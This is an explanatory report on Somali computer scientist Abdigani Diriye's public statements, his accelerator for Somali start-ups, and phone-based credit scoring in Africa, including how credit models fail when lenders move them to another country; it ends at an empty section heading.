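# Abdigani Diriye on African AI capacity and participation in AI governance

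## Diriye's career and public statements

Abdigani Diriye is a Somali computer scientist and entrepreneur who grew up in London. He began as a researcher on search engines, then led a financial services research group at IBM's laboratory in Nairobi. He went on to manage research on the voice of Amazon's assistant Alexa, and later co-founded Odola, a financial technology company for migrants. Alongside these jobs, he helped start Innovate Ventures, an organisation that trains and funds Somali start-ups.

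Artificial intelligence (AI) capacity consists of the people, data, computing power, money and institutions that a country or region needs to build, test and oversee AI. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, institutions and company practices that determine how people build and use it. Diriye's career relates mainly to capacity, since he has built machine-learning systems for African customers and helped to train Somali programmers and founders. He has made no known direct statement on governance.

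### From search engines to finance for migrants

Diriye studied at Queen Mary University of London and King's College London, then completed a doctorate in computer science at University College London in 2012. His thesis examined how the design of search pages serves different needs. In a known-item search, a person wants something they already know exists, such as a particular document, while in an exploratory search, they want to learn about a subject and cannot yet name what they are looking for. He also interned at Microsoft Research and at Fuji-Xerox's laboratory in Palo Alto during these years, according to *Abdigani Diriye*, a profile from the Next Einstein Forum's fellowship programme for African scientists.

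He continued working on the same subject as a postdoctoral researcher at Carnegie Mellon University's Human-Computer Interaction Institute in the United States. He later told Amazon Science, the research publication of a later employer, that he had studied how people can build on each other's learning when they look things up online. He had also contributed to research on using classifiers, programs that sort cases into categories, to understand why users abandon a search. Such classifiers are usually built with machine learning, in which software finds patterns in example data, called training data, instead of following rules written by hand. For a classifier of abandoned searches, the training data would be records of how earlier searches went.

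IBM hired Diriye in 2013, the year it opened the Nairobi laboratory. Koba (2022) wrote in *Somalia*, a profile for the site We Are Tech Africa, that Diriye was promoted to research director in 2016, though the Next Einstein Forum described him as a research manager, which is probably the better title. By August 2017 he led the laboratory's financial services research group, according to CIO Africa's *MIT Technology Review honors two IBM Researchers on Annual Innovators Under 35*, an article based on IBM publicity. The group's main product was a machine-learning system that used people's mobile phone behaviour to estimate how likely they were to repay a loan. Diriye was also working on conversational agents, software that holds a dialogue with its user.

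From 2019 to 2021, Diriye was a research manager in the United Kingdom on Alexa's text-to-speech team, which worked on turning written words into speech. The team used neural models, a kind of machine learning, to make Alexa sound more natural and to vary its speaking style with the situation. He told Amazon Science that he had consciously looked for ways science could speed up economic development in Africa, but he gave no example there of an African language that Alexa could speak.

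He then went back to finance. TechCabal's *Sudan's first YC-backed founders want to build more than startups* (2022) describes the origins of Bloom, a Sudanese company. Its first two founders, Ahmed Ismail and Youcef Oudjidane, had been looking for African fintech firms to invest in when they noticed that few products protected savers against a falling local currency. They decided to build one and recruited Diriye as chief product officer. Bloom planned to let customers save in dollars and spend in Sudanese pounds. It won a place in the winter 2022 intake of Y Combinator, an American accelerator, which is a fixed-term programme that gives start-ups training, mentors and sometimes money. TechCabal's reporter quoted Ismail at length but did not quote Diriye.

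Diriye is now a co-founder of Odola, and biographies that still place him at IBM are years out of date. The World Economic Forum's *Abdigani Diriye*, a profile that was online in June 2026, describes Odola as "a fintech serving migrants". Another copy of the profile, on the Forum's Spanish site, calls it "a neobank", a bank that works through an app and has no branches. *Dr Abdigani Diriye*, the Queen Elizabeth Prize for Engineering's biography of him as one of its judges, gives the firm's name as Odola Group Inc. and says venture capital backs it. It is unclear when Odola was founded or whether it has any connection with Bloom. The two companies had customers with similar problems, but that is not evidence that one grew out of the other.

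The numbers in these biographies deserve some caution. IBM credited him with more than 30 patents and papers in 2017, and the World Economic Forum now credits him with more than 50, but both combine patents and papers, so readers cannot tell from the totals how much peer-reviewed research he has published. The figures for how many people his work has reached are also imprecise. The World Economic Forum says he led machine-learning and voice systems for "millions of people in the Middle East and Africa", while the engineering prize says "tens of millions" without specifying a region. Neither organisation names the products it counted.

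### What he has said in public

Most of Diriye's public statements date from a few months of 2017. That year, TED named him a Fellow and MIT Technology Review included him in its annual list of innovators under 35. Both honours recognised his work with Somali start-ups and drew journalists to him, which largely explains what he talked about.

On 23 May, the day of the TED announcement, Christian (2017) described Diriye in WIRED as a computer scientist trying to shift the story told about Somalia and Somaliland towards technology and innovation. Somaliland is the self-governing territory in the north where Innovate Ventures did much of its work. Christian quoted him on Somali tech culture and his plans for the talk.

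Two days later, IBM (2017) issued a press release that quoted him once. He described his life's work as research on "innovative technologies that address grand challenges facing Africa", along with help for people who invent things or start companies, both there and elsewhere. The quotation covers both halves of his career and is the closest thing to a personal mission statement in the record, but it is very general. He named no technology. IBM's publicists added the references to big data analytics and to "cognitive computing", the company's term at the time for its AI products.

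On 7 August the culture and news site OkayAfrica published a questionnaire he had answered before the conference. The editors presented it under the same theme, his wish to change the narrative about Somalia through innovation.

His fullest account of his motives appeared later that month in MIT Technology Review's *Innovators Under 35* list (Woyke, 2017). He speaks in the first person, but the article is credited "as told to Elizabeth Woyke", a journalist who may have chosen some of the wording and order. He explained that he had fled the civil war as a small child and moved to Britain, where he had family and could get asylum. He said that at university he came to see how fortunate he had been, which led him in 2012 to help start an organisation for Somali "techies". The rest of the account covers the organisation's training programmes and his hopes for Somali investors and emigrants. He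 argued that "innovation, technology, and startups have the potential to fast-track the country's development", but did not mention AI anywhere in the article.

The TEDGlobal talk followed on 28 August in Arusha, Tanzania. TED Blog's *To engage joyfully with the world* (2017), a set of notes from the hall, covers it in one paragraph with a few direct quotations. "There is a renaissance of innovation and technology in Africa," Diriye told the audience. He compared the accelerators and technology hubs of Kenya, Nigeria, South Africa and Rwanda with Somalia, where in his view no start-up culture had existed before. He credited the results of his own programme to the talent and drive of young Somalis. The notes are good evidence for the quoted sentences and the subject of the talk, but weak evidence for how he argued his case.

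Diriye spoke to the news agency AFP at the same conference. AFP's *At TEDGlobal* (2017), published on 1 September, paraphrases his view that his country should do more than spend everything it had on fighting piracy, famine and the militant group Al-Shabaab, and quotes him as saying, "We also need to plan long term." It also paraphrases him as conceding that technology will not solve all of Somalia's problems, then quotes him calling it "a great vehicle to address many other challenges". The concession matters for judging how optimistic he was, but the report does not give it in his own words.

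AFP's biographical details are less dependable. Its reporter wrote that Diriye had returned from the UK to Somaliland about six years earlier to set up incubators and accelerators. Diriye told Woyke that the work began with a two-week coding camp in 2012, during his first visit to the continent in more than two decades. From 2013 he worked for IBM. His own recollections do not always agree either. He told Woyke that he moved to Britain at the age of five, but told Amazon Science that at seven he was living in Somalia, where he took apart his uncle's radio and got an electric shock. The date of the move does not affect his ideas, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on small details in any of these texts, even where he is speaking for himself.

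The Next Einstein Forum's profile also dates from 2017. It mentions the MIT Technology Review honour of that August and places in "last year" a credit system that Diriye has dated to 2016. The profile is the earliest text to connect him at any length with machine learning in Africa, but it only paraphrases him. The forum's writers reported that he "believes" poor access to financial services is one of the challenges for Africa's development, and that a shortage of data about people and businesses makes the problem worse. They wrote that his fellowship aimed to help people securely mine and use their own data to obtain services such as finance and healthcare. Diriye very likely supplied or approved this material, since fellowship applicants normally describe their own projects. However, the wording is the forum's, written to present its fellows to the public, as is the estimate that better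 credit profiles could add up to $400 billion to African output.

On 27 March 2018, Diriye took part in two sessions at the Next Einstein Forum's conference, one for fellows and one called "Africa: The New FinTech Frontier". The forum's speaker page, *Abdigani Diriye*, lists the session titles and gives a short biography. No account of his remarks has been found, so the event is evidence only of his standing in African fintech.

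His next statement came almost three years later, on 4 January 2021, when he thanked the Institut Choiseul, a Paris think tank, on Twitter for naming him among Africa's young economic leaders. He described his team's work as bringing "cutting edge voice technology and AI to the world". Amazon Science reproduced the post in its interview with him, which must date from 2021, because he was still at Amazon and left before the year ended. The interview, in question-and-answer form, quotes him at greater length than any of the earlier texts and is his only extended statement on machine learning in Africa.

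He said there that "we are at the beginning" of using science and machine learning to improve African lives. A child who could put questions to a smart assistant in her own language, he said, would have "access to the same information as a child in Europe or America". He admired how African countries had adapted financial technology to their own needs, citing M-PESA, the Kenyan service that lets people pay by mobile phone without a bank account. He also expected drones to make up for poor roads, as they had begun to do for blood deliveries to hospitals in Rwanda.

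Diriye then pointed out that Amazon was working on similar problems: access to information, ways to pay, and ways to ship products. His list of African opportunities therefore matches his employer's lines of business almost item by item. He may have been sincere, and finance, at least, had interested him long before he joined the company. But he was unlikely to discuss the drawbacks of a foreign company's voice assistant or payment system for African users in an interview published by Amazon, so his not raising them there is only weak evidence that he had no doubts.

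That interview is the latest statement by Diriye found for this report. Web and news searches under his name turned up no talk, post or interview from 2022 to 2026. When Koba profiled him in November 2022, the article reused an old quotation from Amazon Science. Attributing to him any view on recent AI, including the large language models behind today's chatbots, would require a source that these searches did not find.

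### How much of the record concerns AI

| Date | Occasion | Main subject | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2017 | WIRED article by Christian | Somali tech culture | Quotations in a journalist's text |
| 25 May 2017 | IBM press release | His research and support for entrepreneurs | One quotation in employer publicity |
| 7 August 2017 | OkayAfrica questionnaire | The image of Somalia | His answers, under an editor's summary |
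| August 2017 | MIT Technology Review list | Training Somali start-ups | First person, as told to Woyke |
| 28 August 2017 | TEDGlobal talk | Start-ups and young Somalis | Short quotations in TED's notes |
| 1 September 2017 | AFP interview | Start-ups and long-term planning | Quotation and paraphrase |
| 2017 | Next Einstein Forum profile | Finance, scarce data, credit scoring | Paraphrase in fellowship publicity |
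| 27 March 2018 | Fintech panel | Finance | Session title only |
| 2021 | Amazon Science interview | His career and machine learning in Africa | His own words in employer publicity |

Diriye's 2017 statements are mostly about start-ups, followed by finance. Machine learning in Africa is a main subject only in the Next Einstein Forum's paraphrase and in the Amazon interview, and much of what he praised in the interview was not strictly AI. M-PESA is a payment service, and his point about drones concerned roads and deliveries. The only two uses of machine learning in Africa that he has discussed in his own words are the voice assistant for schoolchildren and the phone-based credit score.

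Direct statements from Diriye are scarce, which makes it easy to attribute other people's to him. On the day of Diriye's TED talk, his IBM Research Africa colleague David Sengeh, also a TED Fellow, spoke on the same stage in the morning session about AI tools for detecting disease where doctors are few. TED Blog's *New visions for the world we know* (2017) quotes Sengeh closing with a direct case for African-made AI, arguing that the continent's people will be healthier and wealthier if they learn to use "what AI being developed in Africa offers the continent".

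## Training people and backing start-ups

Diriye's own public case focused on people, mostly young Somalis. He never set it out in one place, but his remarks from 2016 to 2021 form a coherent argument. In its strongest form, it is that Somalia already has plenty of talented people, but they lack training, mentors, money and examples of others who have succeeded.

### The argument from talent

When Diriye's first accelerator ended, VC4A's *Somali accelerator graduates receive $15,000 investment at Hargeisa Demo Day* (2016) quoted him on "the wealth of talent and skill in Somaliland and Somalia". *To engage joyfully with the world* quotes him making a similar point at TEDGlobal, where he praised the "immense talent, drive and creativity" of young Somalis. AFP's reporter wrote in *At TEDGlobal* that, before starting his own programmes, Diriye had seen promising products and ideas emerge from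 a country broken by decades of conflict.

In Diriye's view, a programme has to find able people and equip them. "We hand-pick the most exciting and promising innovators and start-ups," he told AFP, adding that they received training, investment and mentoring. Examples mattered because few people saw starting a company as a viable career. His organisation worked with universities and the government to make start-ups "cool".

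Diriye also faced the objection that Somalis needed food and healthcare more than apps. He told Christian that this had "always raised a question mark" over his work. He answered that the world was moving towards an information economy, so technology would have to be one of the pillars of the country's progress. That is a reason for a poor country to invest in technology at some point, but it does not show that a dollar spent on a start-up does more good than a dollar spent on a clinic, and Diriye did not compare the two.

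In *Innovators Under 35*, Diriye said he hoped to persuade members of the Somali diaspora, including some of his IBM colleagues, to donate their skills and invest.

His hopes for science were broader and less developed, and the organisation he helped to build trained founders instead. The Next Einstein Forum reported that he applied for its fellowship partly to inspire young Africans to join the sciences. Amazon Science's *Abdigani Diriye named among top young African economic leaders* reports that in 2021 he welcomed the Institut Choiseul's decision to include scientists on its list of economic leaders, and spoke of "the prominent role science will have to play" in African development.

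### From a coding camp to an accelerator

Innovate Ventures began in 2012 with a two-week coding camp for about 15 people. Christian reported that poor internet access made it nearly impossible to download a 100-megabyte programming tool. In 2015 the organisation partnered with two non-profits that were already training young Somalis for jobs. Together they picked five start-ups and put them through a five-month incubator, with sessions on marketing, accounting and product design. One winner received about $2,500.

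The accelerator followed in 2016, with three larger partners: the charity Oxfam, the telecoms company Telesom, and VC4A, an online network that connects African start-ups with investors. Diriye had hoped for 40 to 50 applicants and got about 180. By his account, twelve start-ups attended a two-week bootcamp and ten went on to the full ten weeks, although VC4A counted 11 graduates. The property rental site Guriyagleel and the online shop Muraadso each won $5,000. SomSite received $3,000 and Hargeisa Daily Media $2,000.

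In 2017 the programme grew to 12 weeks. It drew more than 400 applicants, according to VC4A's *Somali Accelerator Innovate Ventures invests $30,000 at Demo Day in Hargeisa* (2017). Ten start-ups graduated in October. Bilan Baby, which sold baby furniture and clothes, won $7,000. SAMS, a marketplace for farmers, and Almijet, a digital printing business, got $5,000 each, and the advertising firm Brandkii got $3,000. Muraadso, a winner the year before, received another $10,000.

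The programme had about 40 applicants for every place, so it plainly met a demand. The numbers are weaker evidence of talent, because they include applicants who could not have run a company. Publicity also grew. In 2016 text messages, billboards and online advertising reached almost 250,000 people, and television coverage reached more than a million. A year later VC4A put the combined reach of text messages and television at over two million.

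Diriye told TED and AFP in 2017 that he had trained more than 25 start-ups. The 2015, 2016 and 2017 intakes total 25 or 26, so he was probably including companies that were still on the course. The amounts of $2,500, $15,000 and $30,000 add up to $47,500, which is consistent with the total of almost $50,000 given in Connecting Africa's *Innovate Ventures Accelerator in Somaliland Now Open for Applications* (2018).

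Later totals are harder to reconcile. They come from two more calls for applicants, VC4A's *2019 Innovate Accelerator Program* and *2021 Innovate Accelerator Program*, and from Koba's profile of Diriye.

| Date | Start-ups supported to date | Invested to date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | 25 | Almost $50,000 | Connecting Africa |
| 2019 | Over 40 | Almost $100,000 | VC4A |
| July 2021 | Over 60 | Almost $200,000 | VC4A |
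| November 2022 | More than 54 | Over $150,000 | Koba |

A running total cannot fall, so Koba was probably repeating an older figure, or else the 2021 call overstated the number. Oxfam's count is lower still. Its project in Somaliland accelerated 35 start-ups between 2016 and 2019, according to VC4A's *Oxfam Concludes Work in Progress Project with Success in Somaliland* (2020). The 2016, 2017 and 2019 intakes account for 33 or 34 of those, leaving only one or two that could have graduated in 2018.

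The 2019 intake is the best documented. Oxfam Novib's *Annual Report 2019* (2020), written by Oxfam's Dutch branch for the Dutch foreign ministry, records that Innovate Ventures selected 15 start-ups and that 13 graduated. Women led only two of them. For the first time, two companies came from Mogadishu, and the accelerator paid for their stay in Hargeisa. Five start-ups shared $30,000, and the 13 graduates created 48 jobs, 22 of them filled by young women. That is $625 of seed money per job, which is low, but the figure excludes training costs and assumes that none of the jobs would have existed otherwise.

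In July 2022 Innovate Ventures was still running its accelerator as an Oxfam partner and had already met its full-year target of 30, according to MESAF's *National Employment Forum* (2022), minutes from Somaliland's employment ministry. It is unclear from the minutes whether the 30 were people or companies. No later evidence that the programme was operating has been found.

There is also no public list of which companies survived. One founder from the 2018 intake, Asia Saeed, did become one of the 20 finalists for the Anzisha Prize, a pan-African award for young entrepreneurs, with a recruitment and training platform called 2doon. Oxfam Novib's *What is the Work in Progress! project?* lists a tracer study of Innovate Ventures' activities. Tracer studies follow up former participants, so this one could show which companies survived, but no copy has turned up.

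### Whether accelerators work where start-ups are rare

Better evidence on accelerators comes from elsewhere in Africa. In *The role of entrepreneurial ecosystems for start-up acceleration in emerging markets*, Werner, Sievert and colleagues (2026) studied a pan-African programme for digital farming companies run by GIZ, the German development agency. They compared 72 start-ups that won a place between 2020 and 2023 with 61 that reached the interview stage but were not selected. Because the jury had chosen the more promising companies, the researchers weighted the two groups to match on revenue, age, earlier funding and the jury's scores.

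Taking part raised a typical company's chance of attracting investment within two years from 11% to 32%. This supports Diriye's belief that training and contacts can greatly help founders who already have something to offer.

The effect varied widely around this average. Werner and colleagues also tested whether accelerators help most where investors and advisers are scarce, because the programmes fill the gap, or where they are plentiful, because founders can then put the training to use. They measured this by the number of start-ups in each country that had raised more than $10,000 over the previous decade. The accelerator's estimated effect on the chance of investment was close to zero in countries with few such start-ups, and an increase of about 50 percentage points in countries near the top of the range.

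These results suggest that the lack of a Somali start-up culture, which Diriye described at TEDGlobal, is a reason to expect less from an accelerator such as Innovate Ventures. The finding is uncertain because the sample is small, the researchers estimate that the finding may overstate the true difference between countries by about 65%, and the pattern loses statistical significance when they count only funded farming companies. The companies studied were also further along than most of Diriye's, with median revenue of $60,000. Innovate Ventures also invested its own money in its graduates, so they did not depend entirely on outside investors.

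Werner and colleagues suggest that programmes in such places build networks of local mentors and bring in investors from abroad. Oxfam's partners in Hargeisa had already begun to provide mentors, matching ten start-ups with 13 of them in 2019. Diriye's appeal to the diaspora was an attempt to bring in the investors, so it is more central to his case than his passing mention of it implies.

A shortage of jobs also limits what training can do, since courses can fix only a mismatch in skills. In 2019 another partner in the Oxfam project started weekly sessions in the town of Borama to help young people with job applications. The sessions gradually stopped because there were fewer jobs to apply for. Somaliland's employment ministry took a different view in 2022, blaming a mismatch between the skills of job seekers and those employers wanted, though both explanations can be true.

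### Founders and researchers

Accelerators do not normally produce AI researchers, and nothing suggests that this one did. Its sessions covered marketing, accounting and product design, whereas a researcher needs mathematics, programming, practice in running experiments and criticism of the results from other specialists. VC4A did not describe any of the 2016 and 2017 winners as AI companies. The 2021 call for applicants listed 15 sectors, from advertising technology to telecoms, but not AI.

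This is partly due to the Somali market. An accelerator can back AI companies once there are people able to start them. In Egypt, where the same Oxfam project supported a different accelerator, one of the four companies that won investment in 2019 was Thotron, which used AI to organise the ideas people express in discussions.

Coding schools come closer to training machine learning researchers. Fikrcamp, a later and separate bootcamp that teaches programming in Somali, had placed 117 students in internships or full-time jobs by September 2023, according to TechCabal's *A Somali-based bootcamp is teaching code to young people in native languages* (2023). It had raised $40,000 and had enough money for eight more months. Teaching in Somali removes an obstacle. HargaBits, a digital design school in Hargeisa, had to add intensive language classes because its students' English was too weak for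 many jobs. But a programmer who can hold a job still needs several more years of study to do research in machine learning.

The Deep Learning Indaba, an annual week of teaching, talks and workshops, is Africa's main meeting place for that research. The 2026 event took place at Pan-Atlantic University in Lagos from 2 to 7 August. Opportunities for Youth (2026), a listings site, gives attendance as more than 1,000 people a year from over 45 African countries, while Deep Learning Indaba's *Applications* page gives it only as "hundreds". Either figure is much larger than an accelerator intake of ten companies.

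The Indaba also has a different purpose. Its 2026 theme is "Sovereign Intelligence", which Deep Learning Indaba defines as Africa's ability to "build, steward, and understand its own systems", along with its own data and scientific direction. The organisers also expanded the research paper track for 2026. Folorunso, Ogundokun and Oladipo (2026) report in *Preface* that IndabaX Nigeria, a related conference, received 176 papers in 2026 and accepted 32. Those 32 papers are a direct measure of research output, and Innovate Ventures' figures include no equivalent.

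Most research training happens in universities, through degrees such as the African Master's in Machine Intelligence, and the Indaba gives students teachers, collaborators and an audience. A week in Lagos is not enough to train a researcher. Diriye learned research at universities, not in a start-up programme.

Training and start-up support have begun to overlap. On its *African Startups* page, Deep Learning Indaba invited young companies to pitch to sponsors, exhibit their products and find mentors at its 2026 event, much as Innovate Ventures did on its demo days. Unlike those demo days, the Indaba brings start-ups together with many machine-learning researchers. Shaqodoon, a Somali non-profit that runs HargaBits, has also moved into AI. Its tool NaMaqal, which helps aid organisations make sense of recorded Somali speech, grew out of the years it spent operating a phone-based service called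 Imaqal, according to TechCabal's *How this tech startup helps humanitarian organisations understand Somali*.

### Leaving and giving back

Training people helps a country less if they then leave, and Innovate Ventures' funders were aware of this. The Dutch jobs scheme that paid for the Oxfam project originally aimed to reduce migration by creating work, but had dropped that aim by 2020. In 2019 one of the project's partners screened the film *Dying for Europe* and invited people who had returned from Libya to describe the journey to young Somalis.

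That concern was about young people in general, and it is much harder to establish how many African AI specialists leave. Indaba attendance and IndabaX papers don't show where participants work a few years later, and no figures have been found on how many of Innovate Ventures' founders stayed in the Somali region. So any claim that such programmes slow emigration, or speed it up by making people more employable abroad, is a guess.

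Foreign companies take an interest. Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2026* announced that Google Research and Google DeepMind were sponsoring the Lagos meeting, where their researchers would lead tutorials and workshops and the company would have a booth. Students can learn from researchers they might not otherwise meet. Google also gets an early look at the continent's best young researchers, which would be useful for hiring, although the announcement does not mention recruitment.

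Researchers can work for a foreign company in Africa. Diriye worked for IBM in Nairobi, and only his job at Amazon was in Britain. A laboratory's location and the problems it works on may matter as much to the continent's research capacity as who owns it.

Diriye left Somalia as a child refugee, so his career is not brain drain in the usual sense, where a country trains a scientist and then loses him. Britain paid for much of his education, and Somalia later got some of the benefit. In 2011 he co-founded Worldwide Somali Students & Professionals, a network he led until 2015, and he kept a seat on Innovate Ventures' board while working for Amazon. Horn Diplomat's *Somaliland:Tech Startups in Hargeisa*, an eyewitness account of the 2016 demo day, describes the organisation as a group of Somali professionals and PhDs, some living locally and some abroad.

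The return of skills is therefore well documented, at least on this small scale, unlike the return of money. In April 2017 Alina Vinogradova of VC4A told Hiiraan Online (2017) that "relatively small seed rounds go a long way" in the Somali region, which suggests that even modest investments from emigrants could have mattered. But the published accounts attribute the seed money to the Innovate Ventures Fund without naming its investors, and the backers they do name are Oxfam, VC4A, Telesom and the Dutch government.

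## Missing data, phone-based credit scores and models built elsewhere

Innovate Ventures could give its best start-ups a few thousand dollars, but most small businesses would need a loan. A bank that knows nothing about an applicant will often refuse or ask for collateral. According to the Next Einstein Forum's profile of Diriye, his research at IBM addressed this lack of information, which weak infrastructure made worse, by trying to create the missing credit profiles.

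### How much is missing

Diriye's colleagues at IBM thought the data shortage went well beyond finance. In the conference slides *Practical Machine learning for developing countries*, Wayua (2020) quoted a comparison between the world's datasets and a map of its electricity, with "a mere sprinkling around North Africa, South Africa, Lagos and Kenya".

In Kenya, though, much of the financial data exists, but a few companies hold it. Mwesigwa, Jackson and Csikszentmihalyi (2026), in *Risk, Data, Alignment*, report on nine months of fieldwork in 2025 among people who build credit scores in Nairobi. They say the phone company Safaricom holds over 95% of the country's telecoms and financial technology data. At a workshop on sharing financial data, the industry's first since 2018, representatives of banks and phone companies argued against giving up records they had spent heavily to acquire. So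 part of what Diriye's profile calls sparse data is a problem of ownership, which better machine learning cannot solve.

His figure on financial exclusion needs updating. He told Amazon Science in 2021 that over 60% of African adults had no access to formal banking. The World Bank's *Mobile phone technology powers saving surge in developing economies* (2025) gives account ownership in Sub-Saharan Africa as 58% of adults, up from 49% in 2021, which leaves 42% without an account. The two figures are not fully comparable, because the Bank's leaves out North Africa and includes mobile money accounts, which 40% of adults in the region had in 2024. Diriye may have meant only bank accounts.

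He also said that more than 2 billion people worldwide could not get services such as credit, savings accounts and insurance because they had no credit score or could not pass an identity check. *Cracking the Credit Code* (Singhal and ElShazly, 2026), a report for the International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank Group's private-sector arm, estimates that 1.3 billion adults have no account and that 3 billion lack enough credit history to borrow. His total is therefore too high for adults without an account and too low for those without enough credit history, the group a new kind of credit score might help.

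The claimed gain of up to $400 billion is harder to check because the Next Einstein Forum gave no source for it. The Forum equated the sum with about 12% of GDP, which implies an economy of roughly $3.3 trillion, but it did not name the year or the countries. It also did not explain how credit profiles would produce the growth, which would depend on how many people borrowed, what they did with the money and how many repaid. The figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate of what phone-based scoring could achieve.

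### From phone records to a loan

A credit score estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan. Lenders normally base it on earlier loans, so people who have never borrowed from a bank have no score. Diriye's answer was to use their mobile phone behaviour as a substitute. Systems of this kind generally work as follows:

1. The lender or its phone-company partner asks for the applicant's consent and collects records of calls, airtime purchases or mobile money payments.
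2. Engineers turn the records into features, numbers that a model can compare across people. An example is the total amount of mobile money a person received over six months.
3. They train a model on past borrowers whose repayment record they already know. The ITU's *Use of telecommunications data for digital financial inclusion* describes a system called MobiScore that matches people's call records with credit reports showing their actual defaults.
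4. The model scores new applicants, and the lender accepts those above a chosen threshold. Eshandi, a lender in Zambia, automatically approves very small loans for applicants who score above 0.9, according to Singhal and ElShazly.
5. The lender decides how much to offer. Diriye's team worked on this step too, trying to identify the right amount of credit and suitable products for each person.

Consent in the first step is good practice, but nothing published shows how IBM's partners obtained it. The forum's profile mentions mining data "securely", but a company can keep records secure without having asked people for consent to use them.

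The method works because phone use is related to income and habits. *Big Data Privacy in Emerging Market Fintech and Financial Services* (2023) notes that wealthier people in many African countries tend to make more international calls. Features from call records have also predicted the repayment of small loans in Latin America, according to *Interpretable hybrid credit scoring for thin-file and underbanked populations* (2026).

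Diriye said he helped develop IBM's system in 2016. In 2012, Safaricom and a Kenyan bank had already launched M-Shwari, a savings and loan service that used call records and airtime purchases to score customers. IBM's system was "white-labeled", meaning that other organisations could offer it under their own names, and Diriye said it was available to banks, government institutions and businesses. Its effects are difficult to trace because borrowers would not have known they were using an IBM product.

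Claims about the system's reach also vary. The forum's profile says the approach could evaluate hundreds of millions of people and that a system deployed in East Africa was already scoring millions. An IBM press release of August 2017 went further, crediting the system with "giving millions of people access to micro-loans", although people who are scored don't necessarily get loans. IBM's researchers had worked with an African bank and a mobile operator on a project that issued more than $3 million in loans. If that was the 2016 system, which seems likely, even an average loan of $10 would mean only about 300,000 loans. No approval rate, default rate or independent test of the deployed system has been found.

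A later IBM pilot is better documented. Twiga Foods, a Nairobi company that delivers produce to kiosks, tested IBM's lending software with 220 small food retailers over eight weeks. The Next Einstein Forum's *IBM and Twiga Foods Introduce Blockchain-Based MicroFinancing for Food Kiosk Owners* names Diriye and his colleague Kommy Weldemariam as champions of its deployment. The software scored retailers on their purchases and repayments, then managed each loan on a blockchain, a ledger shared by several organisations. Loans averaged about $30 and retailers increased their orders by 30%, according to GTR's *IBM's latest blockchain venture brings microfinancing to Africa's SMEs*. But GTR mentions no comparison group, and the pilot ran at the end of the year, when food sales may rise anyway. No bank took part, so the pilot did not show whether one would lend based on such a score.

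### When a model crosses a border

A lender entering a new country has phone records for its potential customers there but no record of who repays. It could use a model trained elsewhere, but that model can fail because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is applied to.

In an invented example, borrowers in country A default on 5% of loans if they top up their airtime often and 20% if they top up rarely. A lender there sensibly approves only people who top up often. It then uses the same rule for 1,000 applicants in country B, where frequent top-ups are a sign of living from day to day and people with steady incomes buy airtime in bulk.

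| Applicants in country B (invented) | Number | Default rate | Would default | Would repay | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent top-ups | 200 | 15% | 30 | 170 | Accept |
| Rare top-ups | 800 | 6% | 48 | 752 | Refuse |

The lender accepts the riskier group and refuses 752 people who would have repaid. It expected 10 defaults among its 200 borrowers and gets 30, so it will notice a problem. But it will not find the cause, because people who receive no loan cannot show that they would have repaid it. If the lender retrains its model only on its borrowers in country B, the new data will include nobody who tops up rarely. A small trial would reveal the mistake. If the lender made 100 loans of $10 to people who top up rarely, it could expect about six defaults, a loss of no more than $60.

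IBM's Nairobi laboratory faced this problem in practice. Mwesigwa and colleagues cite work by Skyler Speakman, a researcher there, and his co-authors, who used data from one East African country to launch phone-based credit in another that lacked suitable training data. In a conference talk, *Three Population Covariate Shift for Mobile Phone-based Credit Scoring*, Speakman explained that borrowers differ from phone users in general because people choose whether to apply for a loan, and that before launch nobody knows who the new country's borrowers will be. His method therefore compared all phone users in the first country, the borrowers among them, and all phone users in the new country to predict how the new country's future borrowers would behave.

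Coston, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2019), in *Fair Transfer Learning with Missing Protected Attributes*, tested a simpler correction on data modelled on those of a commercial lender in Africa. In training, they gave more weight to past customers who resembled people in the new country. Each customer of type *x* gets the weight *q(x)/p(x)*, where *p(x)* is that type's share of people in the old country and *q(x)* is its share in the new one. If frequent users made up 80% of customers in country A but are 20% of applicants in country B, each frequent user gets a weight of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, and each rare user gets 0.8/0.2, or 4.

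This corrects for a different mix of people, but it assumes that each type repays at the same rate in both countries. That assumption is false in the invented example. No matter how the lender weights its old customers, frequent users in country A still default at 5% and rare users at 20%, so the lender would keep approving the wrong group in country B. It could correct this only with repayment data from country B, or good local knowledge of why people buy airtime as they do.

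A model moved to a new country may lose little accuracy. Coston and colleagues measured accuracy as the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen repayer above a randomly chosen defaulter, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained in the new country scored 0.658, only moderately better than chance. An imported model scored 0.642 without reweighting and 0.639 with it, so reweighting did not improve accuracy.

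The imported model also produced more equal approval rates, with a largest gap between groups defined by age and gender of 8.1 percentage points, compared with 14.5 for the local model. A version adjusted for fairness cut the gap to 3.3 points but was slightly less accurate. These results are evidence against a general rule that a local model is better in every respect, but they come from two East African countries, so they do not show that a model from further away would perform as well.

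Diriye was not an author of that study, and no warning by him about distribution shift or imported models has been found. He probably knew of the problem, since Speakman's co-author Isaac Markus worked in IBM's financial services group in Kenya, apparently the one Diriye led. The risk is relevant to his work, and it also applies to models built in Africa, since a system built in Nairobi for Kenyans could fail in Hargeisa.

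### Language, roads and compute

Language makes the problem of missing data harder. Diriye hopes that a smart assistant could serve an African child as well as a European one. To do so, the software must recognise the child's speech, produce a correct answer and speak it intelligibly. If each step worked nine times in ten, the whole exchange would succeed only about 73% of the time. Developers also need examples of the language for every step, including children's speech and regional accents.

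Equal access would mean that the assistant answered as accurately in Somali as in English. Developers could check this by asking it the same spoken questions in both languages, but no published test of this kind with Somali-speaking children has been found. Diriye's prediction therefore remains a hope, as it was in 2021, when he worked on only the last of the three steps.

The infrastructure he discussed was mostly physical or financial, such as roads and mobile payments. He also told Amazon Science that Muraadso, the online shop that Innovate Ventures backed, had physical branches where customers could see products before buying them, because Somalia's internet access was limited. He did not discuss compute, the computing power needed to train and run AI models, in any of his known statements.

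That omission matters little for credit scoring. Singhal and ElShazly found that most of the scoring models they studied used fairly simple methods, and Coston and colleagues used logistic regression, a standard statistical technique that runs on an ordinary laptop. Limited computing power can still constrain small firms. Mwesigwa and colleagues observed a Nairobi start-up that sold systems for getting round such limits, including scoring that runs on the customer's phone. Speech and language models need far more computing power, so a Somali company could build a credit score with modest equipment long before it could train an assistant to compete with Alexa.

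### Whether the loans help

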